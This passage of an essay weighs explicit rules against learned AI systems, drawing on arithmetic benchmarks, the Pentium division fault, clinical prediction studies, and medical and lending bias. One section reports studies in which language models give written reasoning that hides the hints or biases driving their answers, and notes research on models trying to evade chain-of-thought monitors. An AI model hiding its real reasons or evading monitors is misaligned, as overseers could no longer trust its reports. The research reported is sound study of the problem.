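These short descriptions of what billions of weights do support predictions, so Worden is wrong that a catalogue of weights is the only possible theory. But they aren't proofs. Goodfire had to push the circles to many times their natural size to change the model's answers, and calls its account incomplete. The method in Claude 3.5 Haiku also depends on the rough estimate being close enough. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of 95. Before people could trust this method as they trust column addition, someone would have to show that the estimate is never that far off for any pair of numbers, and the researchers don't claim to have shown this.

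### Long sums, with tools and without

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, measured how well language models from 2024 and 2025 add. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told it to write only the answer. All the models that worked without tools got significantly worse as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

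Two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the addition errors in the leading models: 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% for GPT-5. In one, the model misaligned the columns by shifting one number sideways relative to the other. In the other, it got a carry wrong in a borderline column, where the digits added up to 9 or 10. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and an incomplete group throws off the alignment.

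Errors on the borderline carries were roughly independent. If a model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, it should get a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and this formula fitted several models well. At *p* = 1%, a model would get a sum with 15 borderline carries right 86% of the time, and a 1,000-digit sum, which has about 200, right 13% of the time. This simple theory also predicts untested cases, but it predicts how often the model will fail.

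Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better at calculation when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script. It still made some errors, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result incorrectly. A person with a pocket calculator can make both mistakes too, because the calculator's guarantee of correctness covers only the calculation itself.

Letting a model work through a problem before answering also greatly improves its accuracy. In the results table of *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 multiplied correctly 14.2% of the time with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

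Newer models are better still. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested models on 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. These three made no mistakes in multiplication and erred only in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Most people could not do nearly as well by hand. But GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete and looked exactly like its right ones, so a user would have had no reason to doubt them.

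### A network with a calculator's guarantee

Mohsenvand's paper is mainly meant to show that a learned network can be exact at every length. He trained a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to carry out the steps of written arithmetic. A conventional program lays the numbers out on a grid and shows the network three cells at a time. The network outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, which the program writes down before moving on. The network sees nothing of the earlier steps except what is in the three cells.

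Since the network's output depends only on those cells, it can face only a limited number of situations. Addition has 242, slightly more than the schoolbook 200 because a cell may also be blank, and all the operations together have 2,446. Mohsenvand ran the network on every one of them, and it was right every time. He also proved, using the proof checker Lean, that a network that is right in all of these situations is right on every calculation made up of them. The proof uses the same induction that justifies column addition.

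Conversely, he proved that if the network can also look back at its earlier steps, as a language model does when it writes out its working, no finite set of tests can establish that it will keep giving correct answers on longer problems. For ordinary language models, this supports Worden.

The guarantee has limits. Networks compute with rounded numbers, so the same weights can behave differently on different hardware. To check this, Mohsenvand measured how far the correct output scored above the next-best one in each of the 2,446 cases, and found that even the smallest margin was large enough that the differences he observed would not change the answer. Heavier compression of an earlier version had produced wrong answers in some cases where the margin had been wide. The guarantee also assumes that the conventional program around the network is correct, and the work is a preprint by the system's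 designer.

Nobody can read the rules of addition in this network's weights, but people have the same grounds for trusting its sums as for trusting a calculator's. Those grounds are a complete check of a finite list of cases and a proof that those cases are enough. Explicit rules make such a check much easier to arrange, but they don't guarantee that anyone will do it.

### The Pentium division fault

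In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed errors in his calculations with prime numbers and traced them to the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor. The circuit worked out a quotient one digit at a time, taking each digit, a whole number from −2 to 2, from a table built into the chip. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0. An affected chip gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

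Intel estimated that about one in 9 billion random divisions would give a wrong answer. At that rate, a million random tests would have had about a one in 9,000 chance of finding the fault. Intel also calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, said it could happen every 24 days. The companies made different assumptions about which numbers people divide, and any error rate measured on random inputs can be disputed on the same grounds. Intel eventually offered free replacements and took a charge of $475 million.

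The table was as explicit as a rule can be, and mathematics determines the correct value of each entry, but evidently nobody had checked every entry in the finished table. Mohsenvand's network also uses a table to divide, and he checked all 400 rows. For division, the opaque system therefore had a better guarantee than the explicit one.

Chip designers responded by relying more on proof and less on testing samples of inputs. Edmund Clarke, Steven German and Xudong Zhao (1996), in *Verifying the SRT Division Algorithm Using Theorem Proving Techniques*, proved that the kind of division method the Pentium used was correct. J Strother Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann (1998) produced a machine-checked proof for the division program of a rival AMD processor. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported, in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution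 Engine Validation*, that proof had become the main way of checking that part of the chip. Defenders of explicit rules can fairly take encouragement from this, because a full check would catch the kind of fault the Pentium had, and engineers learned to do one.

### Judgements without an agreed answer

Intel and IBM had their differences, but nobody at either company disputed what the quotient should have been. Division had a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do, long before the chip existed. A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, so a program without a specification cannot be proved correct.

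Most judgements, unlike division or sorting, don't have a specification. An engineer could prove that the gritting program follows its three rules, but not that the town is right to spend this much on salt to prevent one more accident. A general AI would have to make such judgements all day, and specifying its conduct as a whole is a far harder problem.

When a judgement is a prediction, however, people can check whether it comes true. Psychologists have compared explicit formulas with experts in this way for more than 70 years, and the formulas have done well. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and a formula predicted the same thing, such as success in a training course or whether a prisoner on parole would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

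Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formulas didn't need carefully chosen weights. In one study, judges used ten pieces of information about graduate students at the University of Illinois to predict their grades. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 1 would be perfect. A formula that gave all ten items equal weight reached 0.60. Formulas with random weights averaged 0.51, as long as each weight had the correct sign, positive or negative. The experts were useful for deciding what to measure and whether it should raise or lower the prediction, but the formula was better at combining the information.

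*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, by William Grove and colleagues (2000), is the largest of these comparisons and reviews 136 studies. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than the experts' predictions. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts' were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

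This is strong evidence that a rule short enough to write on a card can beat an experienced professional, but much weaker evidence for rule-based AI over learned AI. The studies compared the formulas with people. Grove and colleagues count any prediction made by a fixed procedure as mechanical, so a trained network would fall in the same category as a formula. Many of the formulas also got their weights from data.

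The formulas also relied on people, who chose the inputs and often coded them. Meehl pointed out that a formula can fail when its inputs leave out something important. A formula might predict correctly, week after week, that a certain professor will go to the cinema, but anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg will rightly ignore it. A readable formula can also contain an input that many people would reject on sight, such as race in some medical formulas.

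### A calculator for ethics

Sean Sweeney's *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator to Align an AGI to* (2024) describes a Python program meant to keep a general AI within ethical limits. The program contains 55 "value changes", which are ways an action can make things better or worse. They include a person dying, damage to property, setting a good example and a plant dying. More complicated acts are combinations of these. Arson, for example, normally involves damaging property, acting against one's conscience, setting a bad example and violating someone's right to property, and it may also involve injury or death.

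Each change gets a numerical weight, and the program adds up the weights for each option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four usual parts of arson count as −10, −5, −5 and −30. Burning down an empty shed then scores −50 and leaving it alone scores 0, so the program would recommend leaving it alone. If there is a 1% chance that somebody is asleep inside, and a death counts as −10,000, the expected score for burning it down falls by another 100, to −150. Sweeney's framework is broadly utilitarian, meaning it aims for the greatest total of positive experience, but it gives separate weight to rights and to how taking responsibility affects a person's self-esteem.

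He considered using a neural network trained on ethical judgements, but preferred explicit calculation because people find it hard to see the contradictions in their own ethics until they apply those ethics to a wide range of cases. Putting a number on everything and running many scenarios should expose the contradictions so that someone can fix them before an AI acts on them. He also suggested that a weaker AI with the same calculator could check a stronger one's decisions. He still wanted others to pursue learned ethics in parallel because he thought an imperfect system would be better than none.

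The program was far from finished. Several of its formulas were placeholders, and Sweeney told readers not to trust its outputs. He planned to adjust the weights until the program stopped making recommendations he considered "crazy". One of his examples is a self-driving car that always sacrifices its passenger to save a pedestrian, even one who deliberately jumped into the road. People could then commit murder by stepping in front of a car. Adjusting the weights this way would make the program more consistent with Sweeney's own intuitions, but the only standard would be what the designer finds acceptable, because there is no right answer to compare with as there is in column addition.

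Sweeney acknowledged that the AI around the calculator would have to work out which of the 55 changes each option might cause, and estimate things like people's ages, their self-esteem and how much each was to blame for being in danger. He suggested that neural networks could supply some of these estimates. If they did, the explicit part of the system would be doing arithmetic on numbers produced by the kind of judgement it was supposed to replace.

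One reader of the post made a related criticism, that the code looked like "a bunch of hard-coded suggestively-named variables" with nothing to connect them to reality. He thought it would be better to work out how an AI could do this reasoning in contact with the world from the start. Sweeney replied that an early general AI probably couldn't derive a consistent ethics by itself, so it would be useful to have one ready, and the AI could then work out how to connect it to what it knew about the world. That leaves the hardest part of the job to the AI, since the program can add −10, −5, −5 and −30 without error but can't determine whether anyone has set fire to a shed.

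## Hidden bias in learned judgements

Anyone who objects to a weight in Sweeney's ethics calculator can find the number and dispute it. A trained network's judgements could be biased without anyone being able to point to the cause, because there is usually no single number to find. But people use "bias" for two faults that don't always occur together.

Bias can mean systematic error or unfair dependence. A thermometer that always reads 2 °C too low has a systematic error, and averaging its readings won't help because the errors all go the same way. Unfair dependence means that a judgement about a person changes with the group that person belongs to, although it shouldn't. A lender might predict correctly that people who grew up in a certain district repay less often, but many people would still think it unfair to refuse a careful borrower for that reason. Better measurements can correct a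 systematic error, but they can't settle whether the lender's decision is fair.

Either fault is hidden if nobody can find it by reading the system. Comparing the results with the truth, or one group's results with another's, may still reveal it.

### A lender that never sees race

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagine a bank that uses a learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the program never sees an applicant's race. But the approval rate for Black applicants has been falling steadily. When someone submits ten real applications that human judges consider equally good, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones.

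If the program is a complicated neural network, they argue, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may see that it uses the addresses of people who were born in very poor areas or used to live there. In a hypothetical example, the tree refuses everyone who has ever lived in one such area and approves everyone else. If 40% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants have lived there, the tree will approve 60% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, even though neither the tree nor its data includes race.

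The approval rates and the ten test applications have already shown the auditor that something is wrong, and they would have done so for a neural network too. The tree also shows the cause, so the bank knows what to remove. This advantage shrinks if the dependence is spread thinly over an applicant's first name, school, employer and shopping habits, because a reader would then see hundreds of branches that each look harmless. The example also gives no special support to rules written by hand, since the tree is learned from data.

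Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want such programs to be predictable, and compare this with the legal principle that judges should follow precedent. Chris Santos-Lang, who writes on machine ethics, instead favours neural networks and genetic algorithms. He argues that the norms of any age must be allowed to change, and that people have been harder for criminals to exploit because they are not fully transparent and predictable. He has a point about exploitation, since an applicant who knows that the tree checks old addresses can leave one out. His point about changing norms is weaker, because a network trained on old lending records will pick up the norms of the people who made those loans, while a bank can change a written rule as soon as its views change.

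### The asthma rule

The best-known real case is a 1990s project that tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. It used the records of 14,199 adults treated in 78 American hospitals. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352, about a tenth of whom had died. Doctors had chosen 46 facts that might help to predict death, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma.

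One of the eight models was a neural network with about 600 weights, and another was a program that learned if-then rules, such as that a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood would survive. All eight performed well. When each model picked out roughly the 30% of patients it rated safest, fewer than 1.5% of those patients had died, and the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. In Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, a cautious setting of the rule learner marked 1,521 of the test patients as low risk. Fifteen of them had died, which was the 1% rate the doctors considered acceptable.

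*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers found a misleading link between asthma and a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. They saw it in a rule that a rule learner had produced from one of the project's datasets. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, so a program that used the rule to decide who could go home would have sent away people who were surviving because of that care.

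The network was more accurate than the readable models. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so random guessing would score 0.5. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the difference in AUC was only about 0.02.

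The researchers still decided that the network was too risky to try on real patients, and used logistic regression instead. They could have corrected the asthma error in the network, for example by removing that input, but they worried that it might have learned other patterns of the same kind. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had made the asthma mistake too, but a person could fix it by changing a single weight.

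Because the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, Caruana and colleagues infer that the network had learned it too, though people often retell this as a story about a network caught making a mistake. The inference is reasonable, but the researchers could have tested it by running the network twice on each patient, once with asthma marked and once without. With 46 inputs, they could have tested every input and all 1,035 pairs this way. The 1997 paper doesn't mention the asthma rule, so the story rests mainly on a later account by Caruana, who co-wrote that paper.

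Reading the rules also didn't reveal everything. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's team said that the records contained similar misleading patterns for chest pain and heart disease. They believed the network had learned these too, but nobody noticed because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. The team found them about twenty years later, when it trained a new kind of readable model on the same patients. The model has 56 parts, one for each input and ten for pairs of inputs, and a doctor can view each as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and it roughly matched the network. For a table of 46 medical facts, the researchers could now use a readable model without losing much accuracy.

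Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a lecture that the uncorrected model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually get, and asthmatics do fare better under that care. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without it.

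Ambrosino and colleagues had already written that any model learned from these records relies on the assumption that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would not die more often at home. Cooper and colleagues made the same assumption, and explained that testing it by sending seriously ill patients home at random would be unethical. Both papers described the weakness in general terms, and the readable rule identified a particular group of people whom it would harm.

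*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005), however, argues that seeking the highest possible predictive performance is important. A network that ranks more patients correctly could save more lives than a readable formula, even if it makes a few mistakes like the one about asthma. But records of hospital patients alone can't show whether it would, because they don't include what happens to people who stay at home.

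### Language models that pass the obvious tests

A large language model accepts any text, so it has no list of 46 inputs to go through. Developers also train these models to avoid prejudiced answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested whether this training removes stereotypes or only their most obvious signs. On existing tests, GPT-4 looked almost unbiased. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

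The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. They gave a model two names or groups and a list of words, and asked it to write one of the two next to each word. In one run, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words, such as "marvelous", and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. The chance of getting that result by tossing a coin for each word is 1 in 65,536. In another run, GPT-4 assigned five of seven science subjects to boys and five of seven humanities subjects to girls.

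In the spring of 2024 they gave eight models more than 33,000 such prompts, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed a bias on 19 of the 21. Other prompts asked for decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to suggest who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give management to Ben. It also tended to recommend people with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. The biases in decisions were weaker than those in word associations, and a few went against the stereotype, such as one in favour of gay candidates.

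These results show that a model can pass a direct test of bias and fail an indirect one, but they are less informative about harm. Bai and colleagues use "bias" to mean a stereotyped association, and writing "Julia" next to "wedding" is neither an error nor an unfair decision. The decision prompts come closer to measuring harm, but they make the model assign two roles to two people, while an employer can interview both. In a sample of more than 33,000, even a slight tendency would be statistically significant. The eight models are also several generations old now.

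*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which gave a related test to 24 models, warns that its scores should be read as measures of explicit word associations, not unconscious attitudes. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT completed one of these word lists and then pointed out the bias in its own answers as soon as it was asked how it might be wrong. A user who thinks to ask can therefore sometimes find the bias without access to the weights.

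*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) found a bias in the opposite direction in a more realistic test of hiring. Karvonen and Marks gave several leading models the same CVs with different names, and added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be highly selective. The models then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. A developer who had corrected for the old stereotypes, assuming that models always follow them, would have made this bias worse.

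Biases can also arise after training. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; last revised July 2026) argues that models can form new biases as they try out options. This could happen even in a very simple program. Suppose that workers from two groups are equally able and each succeeds at a job half the time. The program tries one worker from each group, then always hires from the group with the better success rate. Half the time, one of the first two workers succeeds and the other fails. The program then never hires from the second worker's group again, because that group's success rate is stuck at zero, while the other group's rate includes one success and can never fall that low. Many people would read the program's one-line rule and think it sensible.

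### Reasons that leave out the cause

A language model can add numbers by one method and then describe column addition when explaining its answer. Researchers have therefore tested whether the reasons models give for other answers can be trusted. If those reasons were accurate, nobody would need to read a model's weights to find a bias.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues asked language models about two people in an ambiguous situation, with weak evidence pointing to one of them. They then swapped the details so that the evidence pointed to the other. A model relying on the evidence would change its answer, but the models often chose the person who fitted a stereotype both times. They justified each choice with different details from the story, without mentioning the stereotype.

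In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so readers can't assume that a detailed explanation is faithful.

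Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in their hiring test. The models' decisions depended on race and gender, but their written reasoning gave no sign of it.

Written reasoning still has some use despite these failures. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models have much more trouble hiding something when they need written steps to work it out. But a model can prefer one name to another without written steps, so bias is one of the influences its reasoning is most likely to omit.

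A rule-based system's trace doesn't omit the cause in this way, but it can still fail to show unfairness. In the mortgage example, it would record that the bank refused an applicant because of a former address. An auditor would have to count applicants by race to learn that this rule affects Black applicants four times as often as white ones.

### A race factor in plain sight

Rules carry biases too, and for years one of the clearest was in a formula that any doctor could read. The kidneys remove a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so doctors use the amount of creatinine in a blood sample to estimate how fast the kidneys are filtering. In 2009 Andrew Levey and colleagues published an equation for this, which American laboratories widely adopted. For a man whose creatinine level, *C*, is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is:

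filtration rate = 141 × (*C* ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age (× 1.159 if the patient is Black)

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69, the formula gives 18.0. If he is recorded as Black, it gives 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once this number is 20 or lower, so the same blood test result would qualify a white man but not a Black man.

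The factor was public. Many laboratories printed two results on every report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, and a formula from 1999 had included a similar factor. Levey and colleagues included the factor because the Black participants in their data had, on average, faster filtration at the same creatinine level. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine. Critics replied that the evidence for this was poor, and that race is a crude guide to any one person's body. Starting in 2017, a few hospitals stopped using the factor. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that doesn't use race, which gives 19.1 for the man in the example.

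The American transplant network then banned estimates that depend on race, and from 2023 it made hospitals restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received an average credit of about two years.

The new equation still has systematic error, however. Lesley Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the formulas with direct measurements of filtration. The old formula overestimated the rate by a median of 3.7 units for Black patients and 0.5 for other patients. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 for Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 for others. The change removed the dependence on race but made the estimates less accurate for patients who are not Black.

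Readers could find the race factor by looking at the formula, argue about whether it belonged there, and have it removed. These are real advantages of inspection. But more than twenty years passed between the first such factor and the new equation, and in that time thousands of doctors read the number and used it. Inspection helps only if somebody looks and has reason to doubt what is there. It also couldn't show how large the errors were, so researchers had to measure people's kidney function to find out.

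### Cost in place of need

Some biases come from the task people set a system, and these would remain even if every line of the system were readable. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nurses and appointments. The program did not use race as an input. It gave each patient a risk score and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for extra care.

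The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. If equally sick patients had been treated equally, the Black share of patients above the cut-off would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

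The program's makers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 less per person each year on Black patients than on white patients who were just as ill, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. A program that ranks patients by future cost will therefore place Black patients too low on a list meant to rank patients by need.

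A team of programmers could have written explicit rules for predicting cost and produced the same injustice. Every rule could have been correct, because visiting the doctor less often does lead to lower bills. The mistake was to specify cost as the target when hospitals wanted need. Anyone who read that specification and knew something about American health care could have spotted the problem. This applies equally to learned systems, since their makers also have to write down what they are training for. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to train the program on a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

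### Testing outputs group by group

Obermeyer and colleagues found this bias by comparing scores and medical records between groups. The same method works on any system, however opaque. Language models are easier to test this way than human recruiters, because a tester can run the same CV through a model a thousand times and change only the name, while a recruiter would notice the repetition.

Testers still have to decide which groups to compare. Counting approvals by race will reveal the mortgage lender's bias, but testers won't find a bias against people with a certain accent unless they think to check for it. Bias against small groups is also hard to detect. To reliably detect a difference between approval rates of 60% and 55%, a tester needs about 1,500 people in each group, and few banks receive that many applications a year from a group as small as deaf widowers.

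A comparison also requires a correct answer. Hospital records couldn't have exposed the asthma mistake because they contained the same pattern. A doctor reading the rule could see the problem only because she knew something the records didn't contain.

Testers must also choose what counts as equal treatment, and the reasonable choices can conflict. Imagine a score that sorts borrowers into high and low risk. In both of two groups, 60% of high-risk borrowers and 10% of low-risk ones fail to repay, so the score means the same thing whoever receives it. The first group has 60 high-risk borrowers out of 100 and the second has 20:

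| | High risk | Low risk | Would repay | Would repay, but rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60 | 40 | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Second group | 20 | 80 | 80 | 8 (10%) |

If the bank refuses everyone rated high risk, people in the first group who would have repaid are four times as likely to be turned away. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2016) proves that no score can avoid this kind of conflict unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same failure rate. The proof applies to written rules as much as to neural networks, so making a system readable doesn't remove the conflict.

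Output tests can therefore achieve much of what, according to the third premise, requires reading a system's rules. They can reveal bias in a learned system, give people grounds to contest it, and find unfair effects that a reader of the rules would miss. They are weakest when the test data contain the same mistake as the system, which is when a readable statement such as "asthma lowers the risk" is most useful.

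Removing a bias is also harder in a learned system. The kidney specialists could delete the race factor and refit the few remaining numbers. The developers of a language model usually have to train it further and test it again, without knowing what else the training has changed. Karvonen and Marks did something closer to editing a formula. They found patterns of activity inside the networks that tracked race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. This typically brought the difference in interview rates below 1%, and always below 2.5%, but they first had to work out which of the networks' internal numbers represented race and gender.

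## Whether a named symbol means what its name says

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that systems built from logic or probability are no clearer than neural networks, which he agrees are opaque. He says readers get most of their sense of understanding such systems from the names, which the program never uses. On his view, readers of a program with a variable called "race" would still need to do the kind of search that Karvonen and Marks did inside their networks.

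### Rain, sprinkler and random strings

His example is a causal diagram of the kind associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both whether it rains and whether somebody runs the sprinkler. Either rain or the sprinkler is enough to wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Suppose that on a spring day the chance of rain is 30% and the chance that the sprinkler runs is 20%. The pavement stays dry only if neither happens, so the program calculates the chance of a wet pavement as 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

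If we replace every name in the diagram, including "rain" and "sprinkler", with a different random string, the program still multiplies 0.7 by 0.8 and arrives at 0.44. The same diagram could also describe somebody's sleep, with room temperature and exercise in place of rain and the sprinkler, sleep quality in place of the wet pavement, and the next day's productivity in place of slipperiness. Nothing in the calculation determines which of these subjects the diagram describes.

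Wentworth then considers what researchers hope to find in a neural network, typically a neuron that activates when the network is shown a tree and reliably at no other time. To interpret the causal diagram in the same way, a researcher would have to hide the names and work out from the program's behaviour which node stands for rain. He sees no reason why this should be easier than interpreting the neuron. He suggests it may be lucky that deep learning succeeded, because nobody is tempted to think they understand a node that has no name.

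Wentworth admits that the criticism might seem unfair, because the diagram is not supposed to find rain in the world. He answers that interpretability consists of connecting a system's internal parts with things outside it. If so, whoever attaches the names to the diagram has to make all of those connections.

### McDermott's test

This concern is nearly as old as expert systems. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that his colleagues gave their programs flattering names. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints a passage in which he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding.

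Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, repeats another of McDermott's examples. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link from a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. If someone renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program has recorded that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive. The complaint about untied variable names in Sweeney's ethics calculator is a criticism of the same kind.

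People who write about learned systems also choose wishful names. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) points out that AI researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, and that such shorthand can shape even experts' views of how close a program is to human intelligence. A researcher who calls a neuron a "tree detector" after looking at 50 pictures takes the same risk as McDermott's programmer.

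### A tree variable that drifts

A name can also be accurate at first and become wrong later. Suppose a town has a program for pruning trees, with two rules:

- Rule 1: if an object in the July aerial survey is green and more than 3 metres tall, it is a tree.
- Rule 2: if a tree is within 5 metres of a road, send a pruning crew.

In the first survey, 1,000 objects satisfy Rule 1. Of these, 980 are trees and 20 are walls covered in ivy, so 98% of the objects labeled "tree" are trees. Ten years later, the program is unchanged, but builders have put planted roofs on 220 buildings, and a drought has turned 300 of the trees brown by July. Rule 1 now picks out 680 trees, 20 walls and 220 roofs. Only 74% of the objects it calls trees are trees, and it misses 31% of the trees in town. When the program sends a crew to prune a roof, the trace correctly records that the object was green, tall and close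 to a road.

The meaning of "significant" in MYCIN shifted in a similar way, but because different authors used the word differently. Wentworth commented under his post that variables in large human-written programs often do not match what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are mismatches of this kind.

Another participant thought a readable rule had an advantage even when its name was wrong. If a hand-written tree detector looks for green pixels, anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn. A defender of Wentworth's position replied that such a detector isn't interpretable, since anyone who takes it for a tree detector will make mistakes. The disagreement was partly about the word "interpretable". A person can know exactly what a variable computes even if the variable is misnamed, and this knowledge is valuable. Somebody at the town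 hall could have read "green" in Rule 1 and worried about droughts before the first one came, whereas with a network trained on the same survey, she would have had to think of testing it on brown trees.

### Five parameters and a trillion

Steven Byrnes, who researches AGI safety, thought that Wentworth's point was true and important but that his title was too strong. Byrnes proposed counting unlabelled parameters, the numbers or nodes that affect a system's behaviour but that nobody has matched to anything in the world. A system that does a job with 5 of them is obviously easier to understand than one that needs 5,000. If the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but people can understand neither system. Textbook causal diagrams have a handful of nodes. Byrnes expects that a diagram large enough for general intelligence would have billions of unnamed nodes, inferred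 from data.

Wentworth's argument is therefore weakest for small systems, where names matter less because there are few enough parts to test each one. If the names in the sprinkler diagram were lost, a researcher could probably recover them in a week by watching the five nodes and the weather.

A later exchange about modular arithmetic tested this way of counting. Modular arithmetic works like a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. A programmer can write this in one short line, (a + b) % 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), found that a small network trained on the same kind of problem, with 113 in place of 12, had learned to solve it using sines and cosines.

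On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. A network using this method stores only the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° × cos 150° − sin 270° × sin 150° = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° × cos 150° + cos 270° × sin 150° = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

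The angle with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 is 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

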